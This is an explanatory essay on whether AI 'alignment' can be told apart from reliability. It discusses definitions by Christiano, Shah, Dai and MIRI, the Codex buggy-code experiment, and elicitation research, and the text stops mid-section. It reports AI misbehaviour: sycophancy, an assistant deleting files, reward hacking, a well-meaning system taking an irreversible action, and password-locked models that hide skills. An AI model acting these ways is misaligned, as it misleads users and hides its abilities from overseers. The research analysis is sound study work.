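# Alignment failures and reliability failures: whether the concept of alignment is too broad to tell them apart

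## What is being classified, and why is it disputed?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Reliability, an older engineering concern, is about whether a system does its job consistently. Alignment failures and reliability failures often look the same from outside, and writers on AI disagree about how to separate them. Some call almost any unwanted behaviour an alignment failure, while others keep the term for systems that pursue the wrong goal.

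In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the blogger Ozy Brennan illustrates the problem with a military drone that runs on machine learning and shoots a child, which nobody wanted. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret its camera images. Or it may do both very well but have learned the wrong rule. If all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, it may have learned "shoot people wearing hats" instead of "shoot soldiers", and shot the child for wearing a hat. Brennan calls the drone incapable in the first case and misaligned in the second.

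Brennan's general thesis is that much of what looks like incompetence in AI is really misalignment. The target is a common reason for not worrying about AI, namely that AI systems are bad at things. If a drone misses because it cannot aim, its weakness limits the harm it can do. If it hits the wrong people because it follows the wrong rule, better aim makes matters worse. Brennan puts several familiar faults of language models under this heading, hallucination among them. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, is perhaps the cleanest case. A language model can perfectly well produce a sentence that contradicts its user. But the people who rated its answers during training tended to give agreement higher marks, and so the model agrees even with users who are mistaken. (Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand throughout, and does not mean that these systems are conscious or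 think as humans do.)

Some of Brennan's examples fit less well. Coding assistants sometimes delete important files, which Brennan attributes mainly to training that taught them to make software tests pass, which is not quite the same as writing the code a user wants. But Brennan adds that an assistant might sincerely be trying to do what the user wants without understanding that the user wants to keep the files. That assistant seems more like the drone that cannot interpret its camera feed than the hat-hunting drone.

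A reader's comment beneath the essay criticises this vagueness. The reader asks why any departure from ideal behaviour, including that of "old school buggy code", would not count as an alignment issue. In the reader's view, alignment was worth studying because it named a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as though it were hostile, rather than the ordinary difficulty of getting software right. Most of Brennan's examples seem to the reader to fall outside that risk. The reader does not insist on this, but objects that nobody can settle the matter while the concept is so loosely defined.

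Brennan's partial answer is that a misaligned system does not get safer as it gets more skilful. This distinguishes the two drones, but it does not obviously distinguish the hat-hunting drone from a spreadsheet with the wrong formula, which also computes the wrong thing flawlessly, and does so faster on a faster computer. The reader's own standard, hostility, is also hard to apply here. The hat-hunting drone is not hostile to anyone, but that makes little difference to the people it shoots at.

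### Why training leaves behaviour open

The spreadsheet comparison is imperfect because somebody typed the wrong formula into the spreadsheet, whereas nobody typed the hat rule into the drone. This difference matters for everything that follows.

Programmers write the rules for conventional software, but in deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, developers supply examples and let an algorithm find the rules. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, a neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network's output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that the output would have been better, and this is repeated over enormous numbers of examples.

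A language model is trained in stages. In pre-training, it is trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever in the model produced outputs with good scores and weakens whatever produced bad ones. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The drone's developers likewise provide pictures and scores, and its operating rule is whatever the finished weights happen to compute.

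Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. But the held-back data comes from the same source as the rest, so in Brennan's example those pictures also show soldiers in hats and civilians without them, and the hat rule gets a perfect score. The rule fails when the drone flies over a village where children wear hats. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use.

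Larger models and more data have not solved the problem. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as a continuing challenge for modern language models and notes that some of what changes between training and use never appears in the text. Established corrections do not address these changes because they rely on differences the model can detect from the text.

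A toy case shows why good performance on the training data settles so little. Suppose the data consist of two points: when x = 0 the right answer is 0, and when x = 1 the right answer is 1. The rule y = x fits both points exactly. So does y = x². At x = 3, however, y = x gives 3 and y = x² gives 9. Nor are these the only candidates. The formula

y = x + c·x(x − 1)

fits both points whatever number c stands for, because the added term is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. With c = 0 it is the straight line, and with c = 1 it is the square. At x = 3 it gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A third data point at x = 2 would separate the line from the square (2 against 4), but then an added term c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) opens the question again. However many points there are, something besides the data has to pick the rule. It might be a built-in preference for simple formulas, or just the place where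 the search happened to start.

Suppose someone wanted 3, but the system squared the number correctly and returned 9. People can disagree about whether to call this a lack of skill, a wrong aim or neither. This is the same dispute as the one about the drone, but in an example that involves no violence.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that working systems have the same gap. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained the same system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models scored about the same on held-back data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-back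 data does not reveal. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

If the only problem had been a mismatch between the training data and the world, models trained in the same way should have failed in the same way. Instead, how each model behaved depended on choices that nobody had thought important. The experiment used systems from 2020, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current models, but the reasoning behind it still applies. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) used this idea to develop a measure of how many ways there are to fit the same data and still give different predictions elsewhere.

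D'Amour and colleagues describe a real case similar to the hats example, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the photograph of the skin may not have contained, so the best-scoring rule on that data had to use it, and a different random seed would not have helped. This case is therefore not underspecification in the strict sense.

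The drone in Brennan's story could be a case of either. If uniforms and weapons are enough to identify every soldier in the pictures, "soldier" and "hat" score equally well, and chance or some built-in bias in the training process determines which one the drone learns. If the pictures are blurry and the hat is often the only clear sign, training will push the drone towards hats every time. A developer trying to repair the drone would want to know which case applied.

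### The terms

The argument over such cases uses a handful of words that sound interchangeable and are not.

*Capability* is what a system could do under suitable conditions, including skills it does not show by default. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do, given what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about age or gender. It finds the best assignment whenever those factors are absent, so its bad assignments come from bias rather than a lack of skill.

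They also put the contrast into mathematics. A standard model from the theory of testing gives the chance of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a (a positive number) sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more capability always helps. Propensities do not work like that. Too much caution can ruin a decision and so can too little, so the team replaced the single threshold b with a lower and an upper limit, and success is likely only between them. In one of their illustrations a system that likes the colour red has to choose the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight fondness for red leads to the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot, the system can like red a good deal and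 still choose correctly.

Estimates of capability and propensity together predicted the behaviour of language models better than either did alone, which is decent evidence that the distinction is real. But the team isolated propensity by writing questions so easy that models rarely failed for lack of skill. When a model fails in ordinary use, lack of skill may be the cause.

*Reliability* here means how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines it as consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and distinguishes it from robustness, which is success when something disturbs the system or its surroundings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. Theirs covers four things: whether an agent (an AI system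 that takes actions by itself) behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it withstands disturbances, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and whether the harm stays limited when it fails. They treat all four as independent of capability, so a modest system can be reliable within its limits and a highly capable one can be unreliable. In their tests of 15 models released over about two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

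Bengio and colleagues use a still wider definition in their report's chapter on malfunctions, where they describe reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. By this definition, the hat-hunting drone is unreliable even if it hits hats consistently. The report's glossary also defines alignment by reference to human intentions. "Reliability," like "alignment," can therefore be defined broadly enough to cover both kinds of failure.

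*Extrapolation* means applying what a system learned from its training data to inputs unlike that data, such as x = 3 in the toy case. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as true, such as a reference to a court case that never took place.

### Two questions

Much of the disagreement between Brennan and the reader comes from confusing the question of what caused this failure with the question of which causes the word "alignment" should cover.

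What caused the failure is a question of fact, even where the answer is hard to get. Somebody could in principle find out whether the drone's behaviour depends on hats, but watching the failure is often not enough. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan make a related complaint about AI testing in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). They argue that major benchmarks measure what AI can do, and that none measures whether it does what the user means. A friend whom you ask for coffee will not bring you a bag of raw beans. If an AI system did, it might not know that people mean a drink, or it might know and not act on it, and the beans alone would not show which.

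Which causes of failure should count as misalignment is a question about how to use language, so no experiment on the drone will answer it. Two engineers can agree on every detail of how the hat rule got into the weights and still disagree over whether the drone is a misaligned weapon or a badly trained image classifier. Even if they agreed on a definition, they might not know whether the drone fits it. The choice of word may affect who works on the problem and how worried they are, and people have to defend it on those grounds rather than by citing the damage the drone did.

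Research published in 2026 classifies hallucination in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. The test measures eight misaligned behaviours, including hallucination, deception and anti-human sentiment. A table of failure modes in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists hallucination alongside resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues place it under reliability, with botched calculations. These works could agree on all the facts about why language models make things up and still classify hallucination differently.

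Domingues and colleagues warn that a model may look misaligned when further training has merely damaged its abilities, so they measure capability and coherence separately. Those measurements help identify what caused a bad answer, but including hallucination in the list of eight is a separate decision about how to classify such answers.

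## What do the main definitions of alignment count as a failure?

The best-known narrow definition of alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In April 2018 he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He was thinking of something like a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help an employer. Such an assistant still makes mistakes, and Christiano did not want to call the assistant misaligned for each one.

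Christiano listed errors that an aligned assistant could still make. It might misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what its operator wants at a given moment. It might know too little about the world to notice that an action has a side effect, or too little about the operator to realise that the side effect is bad. It might also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which could be far worse than the other errors. Teaching the assistant more about the world would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano used "aligned" to describe its motives.

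Christiano used an example to make the definition more exact. A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), A is not, because the particular thing A is trying to do is buy apples, and H doesn't want that. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do whatever H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned.

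An aligned system would also try to find out what H prefers. Before leaving for the shop, it would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is about H's preference, and how much the question would annoy H. It can misjudge this too and still be aligned.

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He hoped it pointed at a more exact concept, but thought this might not become clear until the field had made a lot of progress. One difficulty is defining what "trying" means for a machine. A system may not be trying to do what its developers trained it to score well on, just as humans mostly aim at things other than reproductive fitness, which evolution optimised them for. "What H wants" seemed to him even harder to define, and he considered working it out part of the alignment problem.

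Christiano also doubted that his definition applies to very weak systems. If an assistant can't recognise H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H. The hat-hunting drone in Ozy Brennan's essay may be such a system. To be sincerely mistaken about what its operators want, the drone would need some internal representation of them and their wishes, which an image classifier attached to a gun probably lacks. Brennan calls the drone misaligned, but on Christiano's definition it may be neither aligned nor misaligned.

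### Two ways to divide the problem

In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described two ways of breaking up the task of building AI systems that do what we want.

One approach is to define the behaviour we want and then work out how to get a system to produce it. Shah called this the definition-optimisation decomposition. It suits a common mathematical picture of AI, the expected utility maximiser, which assigns a number to every possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest average. Designers can write down the wrong numbers, or build a machine that doesn't properly maximise the right ones. The system is safe only if both steps succeed, so the safety problem includes both.

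In the motivation-competence decomposition, developers first build a system that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Only the first step, motivation, corresponds to Christiano's "alignment".

The kind of failure the apple-buyer exhibits depends on how it was designed. Suppose its designers had to write down H's tastes in advance and wrote "apples". That is an error in the definition, and a more powerful optimiser would only buy the apples more efficiently. If they had instead built a system that tries to please H and forms its own beliefs about H's tastes, buying the same apples would be a lapse in competence.

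Shah preferred to split the problem into motivation and competence, mainly because he expected incompetence to cause small problems and bad motives to cause large ones. He also noted that people already manage the motivation part, since he could imagine a human really trying to help him, but not one who could state his goals exactly or pursue any goal optimally. He thought a slightly wrong definition could be very dangerous because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it hard. Slightly wrong motives might do less damage, though he admitted that this depends on what "slightly" means. The disadvantages he listed were that the approach was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

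Later in the discussion, Shah conceded that some AI systems are too weak for anyone to talk coherently about their motivation, and that this was probably true of every deep-learning system. He said this before today's AI agents existed, but it means that the definition he was defending probably didn't apply to any deep-learning system at the time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. Suppose somebody solves the motivation problem by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. The imitation is only as capable as that person, and there is no obvious way to make it more capable. A correct statement of H's goals would be easier to reuse, since developers could put it into different powerful optimisers. Dai also thought it would be easier to trace a failure to either the statement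 of goals or the optimiser than to either motivation or competence.

### Producing good outcomes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has used "alignment" more broadly. In 2015 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described AI alignment on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, as the entire field concerned with building very capable AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This definition doesn't mention what the AI is trying to do. Arbital also describes an ideal, a "totally aligned" agent, which can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome. The apple-buyer isn't totally aligned, because it is wrong about the value of an orange.

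The Arbital article includes so much because it argues that getting good outcomes from an advanced machine should be part of the ordinary problem of building one. It compares this to bridge building, where engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

Dai defended the broad usage in an exchange with Christiano and Shah. He worried that the narrow definition moved problems he thought urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", where people would take them less seriously. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system could sincerely try to help people and still corrupt their values. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or it could invent something far more addictive than video games. It might also, at their request, come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

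Dai raised a related case in which H is wrong about H's own values and therefore asks for something harmful. A system that tries to do what H asks seemed to him aligned in Christiano's sense but not in MIRI's. Christiano replied that by "what H wants" he meant a hard-to-define idealisation of H's wishes, not whatever H says. This brings the two definitions closer together but makes Christiano's narrow definition harder to apply, because an observer has to know what H would ideally want as well as what the system is trying to do.

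Christiano objected to the Arbital definition mainly because it excludes almost nothing. Any work on prediction would count as alignment research, because better predictions lead to better outcomes. So would making an AI system better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war. Nearly everyone who works on AI thinks their work helps it produce good outcomes. Dai was willing to include at least the most important kinds of prediction, and he suggested limiting the term to problems that AI makes much worse and those that AI design could help solve.

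I think Christiano is right about this when it comes to classifying failures. If every bad outcome is an alignment failure, then an engineer who hears that something was an alignment failure learns only that the outcome was bad.

Other definitions are at least as broad as Arbital's. *Don't call it AI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes alignment as the technical problem of making highly capable systems produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Taken literally, this would count a typing error as misalignment. The Axios article *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also uses a behavioural sense, describing the alignment problem as getting software to respect "the implicit ethical and practical boundaries humans take for granted". In the AI breaches it discusses, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means.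 Under Christiano's definition, whether each breach was an alignment failure would also depend on whether the agent was trying to act as its users wanted.

A system can fail the narrow definition of alignment, which concerns intentions, without failing the broad one, which concerns outcomes. An AI system might want to kill everyone but do only useful work because its developers have restricted it so well. It would be badly misaligned under the narrow definition, but aligned under the broad one because it has so far brought about what people want. One participant in a forum debate found it incongruous to call such a system aligned. Another replied that many political alliances work in much the same way.

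### How the word came to have both meanings

The phrase "value alignment" appeared in a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, and MIRI adopted the word "alignment" at around the same time. According to MIRI's Rob Bensinger, the institute coordinated with Russell because it wanted to replace its older term, "Friendly AI", with one that seemed more neutral. "Friendly AI" had always covered the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe and controllable, but "friendly" made it sound as though the only difficulty was giving a machine good values.

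Christiano had been calling his subject "AI control", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2017, in an email discussion with people from MIRI, Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" instead. Christiano took this to mean getting an AI system to act on behalf of the people who build it, which to him meant getting it to try to do what they want. He later wrote that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended. He was also not always consistent. In a 2017 document he described alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which sounds much more like Arbital's definition than the one he gave the following year.

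Even the early texts don't settle which meaning came first. A 2014 MIRI paper calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano considered this basically the same as his own definition. Dai thought the word "reliably" suggested otherwise, since most people would say that a system pursues beneficial goals more reliably if it correctly works out that H prefers oranges than if it brings apples by mistake.

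Christiano proposed using "beneficial AI" for the broad sense and "AI alignment" for the narrow one. Dai thought this was the best option on the merits if everyone could coordinate on it, but that didn't happen. Christiano instead began adding a qualifier, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he called his version "intent alignment". His stereotypical example of a misaligned system was one that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

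Bensinger attributes the confusion to Russell and Christiano wanting "alignment" to mean something different from what MIRI wanted, and to MIRI failing to communicate this in time. He has given up on a single definition and asks only that people say whether they mean "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when it makes a difference. But he disputes that the word was always obviously about intentions. If somebody says that Russia and China are aligned, he assumes that their circumstances and capabilities matter as well as their intentions. Engineers also align components that have no goals.

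### Instructions and true goals

The terms "intent" and "outcome" don't capture the distinction between a person's goals and what that person wants an AI system to do. A user of the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, pointed out that these can differ. An employer may care a great deal about their elderly parents' welfare without wanting an employee to look after them. Combining this distinction with the one between intending and achieving gives four possibilities.

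| | What the person wants the system to do | The person's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The system intends it** | It tries to carry out the task | It tries to advance the person's goals, whether or not the person asked |
| **The system achieves it** | It succeeds at the task | It succeeds in advancing the person's goals |

Christiano's definition belongs in the top left. The questioner assumed that "outcome alignment" belonged in the bottom right, but someone who used the term replied that it belonged in the bottom left. This person saw the right-hand column as just a special case in which what someone wants is for the system to work out their true goals and pursue them.

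The columns differ in what counts as a failure. An AI assistant that rearranges its user's finances to pay for the parents' care, without asking, may serve one of the user's true goals very well, but it is not doing what the user wanted it to do. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar division. "Aimability" means getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, whether that is good or bad, so an AI system that flawlessly helps a poisoner shows no failure of Aimability. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes.

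The bottom row has the problem Christiano found in Arbital's definition, since a system can miss an outcome merely because it isn't clever enough. The forum reply suggested correcting this by holding the difficulty of the thinking fixed. Research then counts as capability work to the extent that it makes harder outcomes achievable, and as alignment work to the extent that it makes the outcome more desirable without requiring harder thinking. The same idea can be applied to a single failure by asking whether a system of the same ability could have achieved a better result.

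### Well-meant catastrophes

Shah's preference for the motivation-competence split relied on the assumption that incompetence usually leads to small problems. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, challenged this in a later review of Christiano's post. She argued that a system with good intentions might make mistakes that "take the form of sophisticated plans" and are catastrophic for the user.

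Her main example is an AI system called Alpha that is trying to help its user. Alpha comes to believe that it is in a simulation controlled by Beta, a hostile superintelligence, and that the user in this simulated world would approve some irreversible action. Alpha takes the action, but the user in the real world never wanted it, and it serves Beta. Alpha's intentions were good throughout, at least by its own standards.

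Shah agreed that this could happen in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially if developers were training systems to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them. He added that it would be hard to call Alpha intent aligned if it could predict that the user would refuse. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because it believes in a world where the user says yes. And if safety depends on corrigibility, then intent alignment is not enough by itself.

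I find the general point more convincing than the example, because it requires only a system that plans very well and has one important belief wrong. Shah's best answer was that intent alignment can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every disaster. In his illustration, you have to say whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Another is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine is the better bet. It gets all 21 flips right about 81% of the time (0.99²¹), and even when it makes an error the majority usually stays the same. The perfect machine gives you a 75% chance of the right answer, counting a lucky guess if it isn't ready. This is a good reason to work on intent alignment, but Shah's answer accepts that some catastrophes would fall outside the definition.

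Christiano almost certainly agreed, since his own list of errors included accidentally building an unaligned AI. But in reply to a similar case from Dai, he counted more as misalignment than one might expect. Dai imagined an AI imitation of a well-meaning human that can question a superintelligent "oracle". The imitation carelessly asks something that leads the oracle to work on a destructive plan, and the world ends. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai objected that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wants.

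Christiano answered that the oracle is not aligned when it receives such questions, and that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask them. On this view, the disaster is an alignment failure after all. Dai concluded that alignment is then a property of a system in a particular situation, not of the system alone. The same system, with the same weights, could be aligned during testing and misaligned a week later because somebody asked it a different question.

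### One misread instruction

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to "clear out the old results", meaning that it should archive the files. The assistant interprets this as a request to delete them, and does so. Assume for now that it was trying to do what the user wanted.

| Definition | Is this an alignment failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's, read de dicto | No | The assistant was trying to do what the user wanted |
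| The same words, read de re | Yes | The assistant was trying to delete the files, which the user did not want |
| Motivation and competence | No | Its motives were good, and its understanding was poor |
| Definition and optimisation | It depends | The objective may have been wrong, or the assistant may have pursued the right objective badly |
| Arbital's | Yes | Running the assistant produced a bad outcome |
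| Outcome alignment with difficulty held fixed | It depends | An equally able assistant might or might not have understood the instruction |

(Arbital's definition is meant for much more advanced machines, so applying it to a coding assistant stretches it a little.)

The "no" in the top row becomes harder to defend as the misreading gets worse. Kosoy made this point with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. If the system starts with bad assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer and pursue an entirely wrong goal. Kosoy asked whether it would still be intent aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants and is just wrong about what that is. She could not see where to draw the line between being wrong about the user's wishes and pursuing something unrelated.

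Shah said the system she described would not be intent aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. He was therefore willing to call a system misaligned because of what it had inferred about people, while the apple-buyer, which had also inferred something false, still counts as aligned. He thought the answer would usually be fairly clear to someone with all the information about the situation. For the deleted files, that information would have to include what the assistant would have done if it had understood the instruction.

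## Can a failure be sorted by asking whether the system could have done better?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to classify failures without knowing what a machine is trying to do. In *What is the alignment problem?* he says that a system needs both capability and alignment to perform well. Capability means that the system could do the intended task, and alignment means that it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is therefore a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

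When the coding assistant deleted its user's old results, the failure was a capability problem if the assistant had no way to archive files, and an alignment problem if it could have archived them. If it could archive only the small files but deleted all the files, the failure was both.

Leike's everyday examples of misalignment include a stranger who cuts in line and a computer that restarts without saving your file. He is fairly confident that the people and systems involved didn't lack the ability, and says "they just decided not to". A reader commenting on the essay asks what it means for a system to decide, and how anyone could be sure that capability had nothing to do with it. The computer fits Leike's description poorly, because it saves files all the time but didn't choose to lose this one. A programmer probably never told it to save before restarting.

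Leike's example of a hard case is a customer-service representative who doesn't answer a caller's question. The representative may not know the answer, which is a capability problem, or may be under orders not to give it, which is an alignment problem. The caller can't easily tell which. Showing that a system is misaligned requires proving that it could do something it isn't doing, which Leike considers very hard in general. He says this is why he used to lump alignment and capabilities together.

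### The Codex experiment

Leike points to an earlier attempt to supply such a proof. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is about Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub to write programs. The paper gives sufficient conditions for calling such a model misaligned. Suppose a user would prefer output A, but the model produces output B. The model is "intent misaligned" if it can produce A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

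They interpreted "capable" generously, to include latent skills. A model is capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, altering its internals, or fine-tuning it on much less data than it was pre-trained on. It is also capable if it can do another task that requires the same skill. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits, though it might use a method nobody thought of that doesn't involve adding single digits.

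The team used this roundabout definition because it was unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions. They guessed that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the text it is given than "trying" to help. If so, it should follow buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could write better code.

To test this, they used 158 programming problems, each with a description, a correct solution and tests. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Before each new problem, they put three solved examples in the prompt, either all correct or all subtly wrong. They also tried prompts with no examples, and others with an added instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

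Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even without examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of. Codex is obsolete, but the experiment's design is still useful because it compares a model with itself.

The correct examples showed that Codex could write better code after a clean prompt, but didn't quite show that it could do so after a buggy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve right now. Similarly, Codex had the general ability to write good code, but the buggy examples may have been so unlike its training data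 that they took away the specific ability. That would make the result a robustness failure, as Chen and colleagues recognised. They thought this was unlikely to explain much, which seems reasonable, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug.

The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The team assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, and inferred that it could distinguish the two situations. This is plausible, but half of the definition depends on it.

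Rohin Shah praised the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021 because it seemed to show a model that "knows" how to do what we want but isn't "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that a model trained to find the most probable continuation is behaving as intended when it continues buggy code with buggy code. Shah replied, "I care whether it solves my problem." He pointed out that a system that exploits a badly designed reward is also doing what its training rewarded, and people call that misaligned. He added that he meant only that Codex wasn't motivated to help, not that it was motivated to do something else. So a model can fail the Codex test without having a wrong goal, or any goal.

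### Three ways to bring out a skill

Later research has mostly improved the evidence for the claim that a system "could have" done better. Researchers gather this evidence through elicitation, most simply by changing the prompt. If the coding assistant archives the files when the user adds "think about what I probably meant", it already had the skill.

But a prompt can also supply the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) therefore says that a model has a capability if it demonstrates it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, a fair test of whether a model can translate French words into English could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't give it a French–English dictionary. Telling the coding assistant that the user wants the files archived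 obviously gives away the answer. Asking "might the user want to keep these files?" is harder to judge, because it directs the assistant's attention to the one thing it had overlooked.

If a new prompt doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the model couldn't have done better, since a better prompt may exist. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models long after their release. Under Leike's scheme, a failure could therefore move from "capability" to "alignment" because somebody found a better prompt, although the model hadn't changed.

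Another method is to let the system try many times. Shah's newsletter gives results for a version of Codex with extra training on similar programming problems. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests on 78% of the problems. The figure fell to 45% when the researchers picked only the attempt with the highest average log probability, a rough measure of how likely the model was to write it. So on about a third of the problems, the model wrote a correct program but gave a higher score to a wrong one. This measure doesn't show that the model could recognise the correct programs it wrote on those problems.

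A single success among many attempts may also be luck. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question will be right at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A correct program is much harder to produce by chance, but a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will still succeed at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time. Similarly, anybody who rolls a six was able to roll one in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple sense, but not in the sense that requires control.

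*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of reach if the chance of success is practically zero, and as a stable capability only if the chance exceeds a chosen level of reliability. Many tasks lie in between, and for those "could it have done better?" has no yes-or-no answer. A single failure is also weak evidence, because it may come from unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out.

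Fine-tuning is the most powerful of the three methods. To test it, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with known hidden skills. They trained each model to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password.

On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance well below the level the password unlocked, no matter how many the team used. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. This often worked, but it did poorly on maths when the locked model had learned to imitate a model so bad at maths that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward.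 An engineer who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the maths skill was missing.

Researchers had deliberately put a simple lock in these models, and skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

### When fine-tuning teaches

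If an assistant improves after fine-tuning, the examples may have brought out a skill it already had or taught it a new one. The two cases can start and end with the same scores. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling them apart by how much information the model has to absorb.

Before each training example, the model gives some probability p to the correct answer. The more the answer surprises the model, the more bits it would take to encode, namely −log₂ p. The team adds up how much more each example costs than a new example will cost the finished model:

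EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its total excess above 0.5 is 2.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 1.25 bits per example, so its total is about 1,250 bits. Both models improved by the same amount, but the first probably had the skill already.

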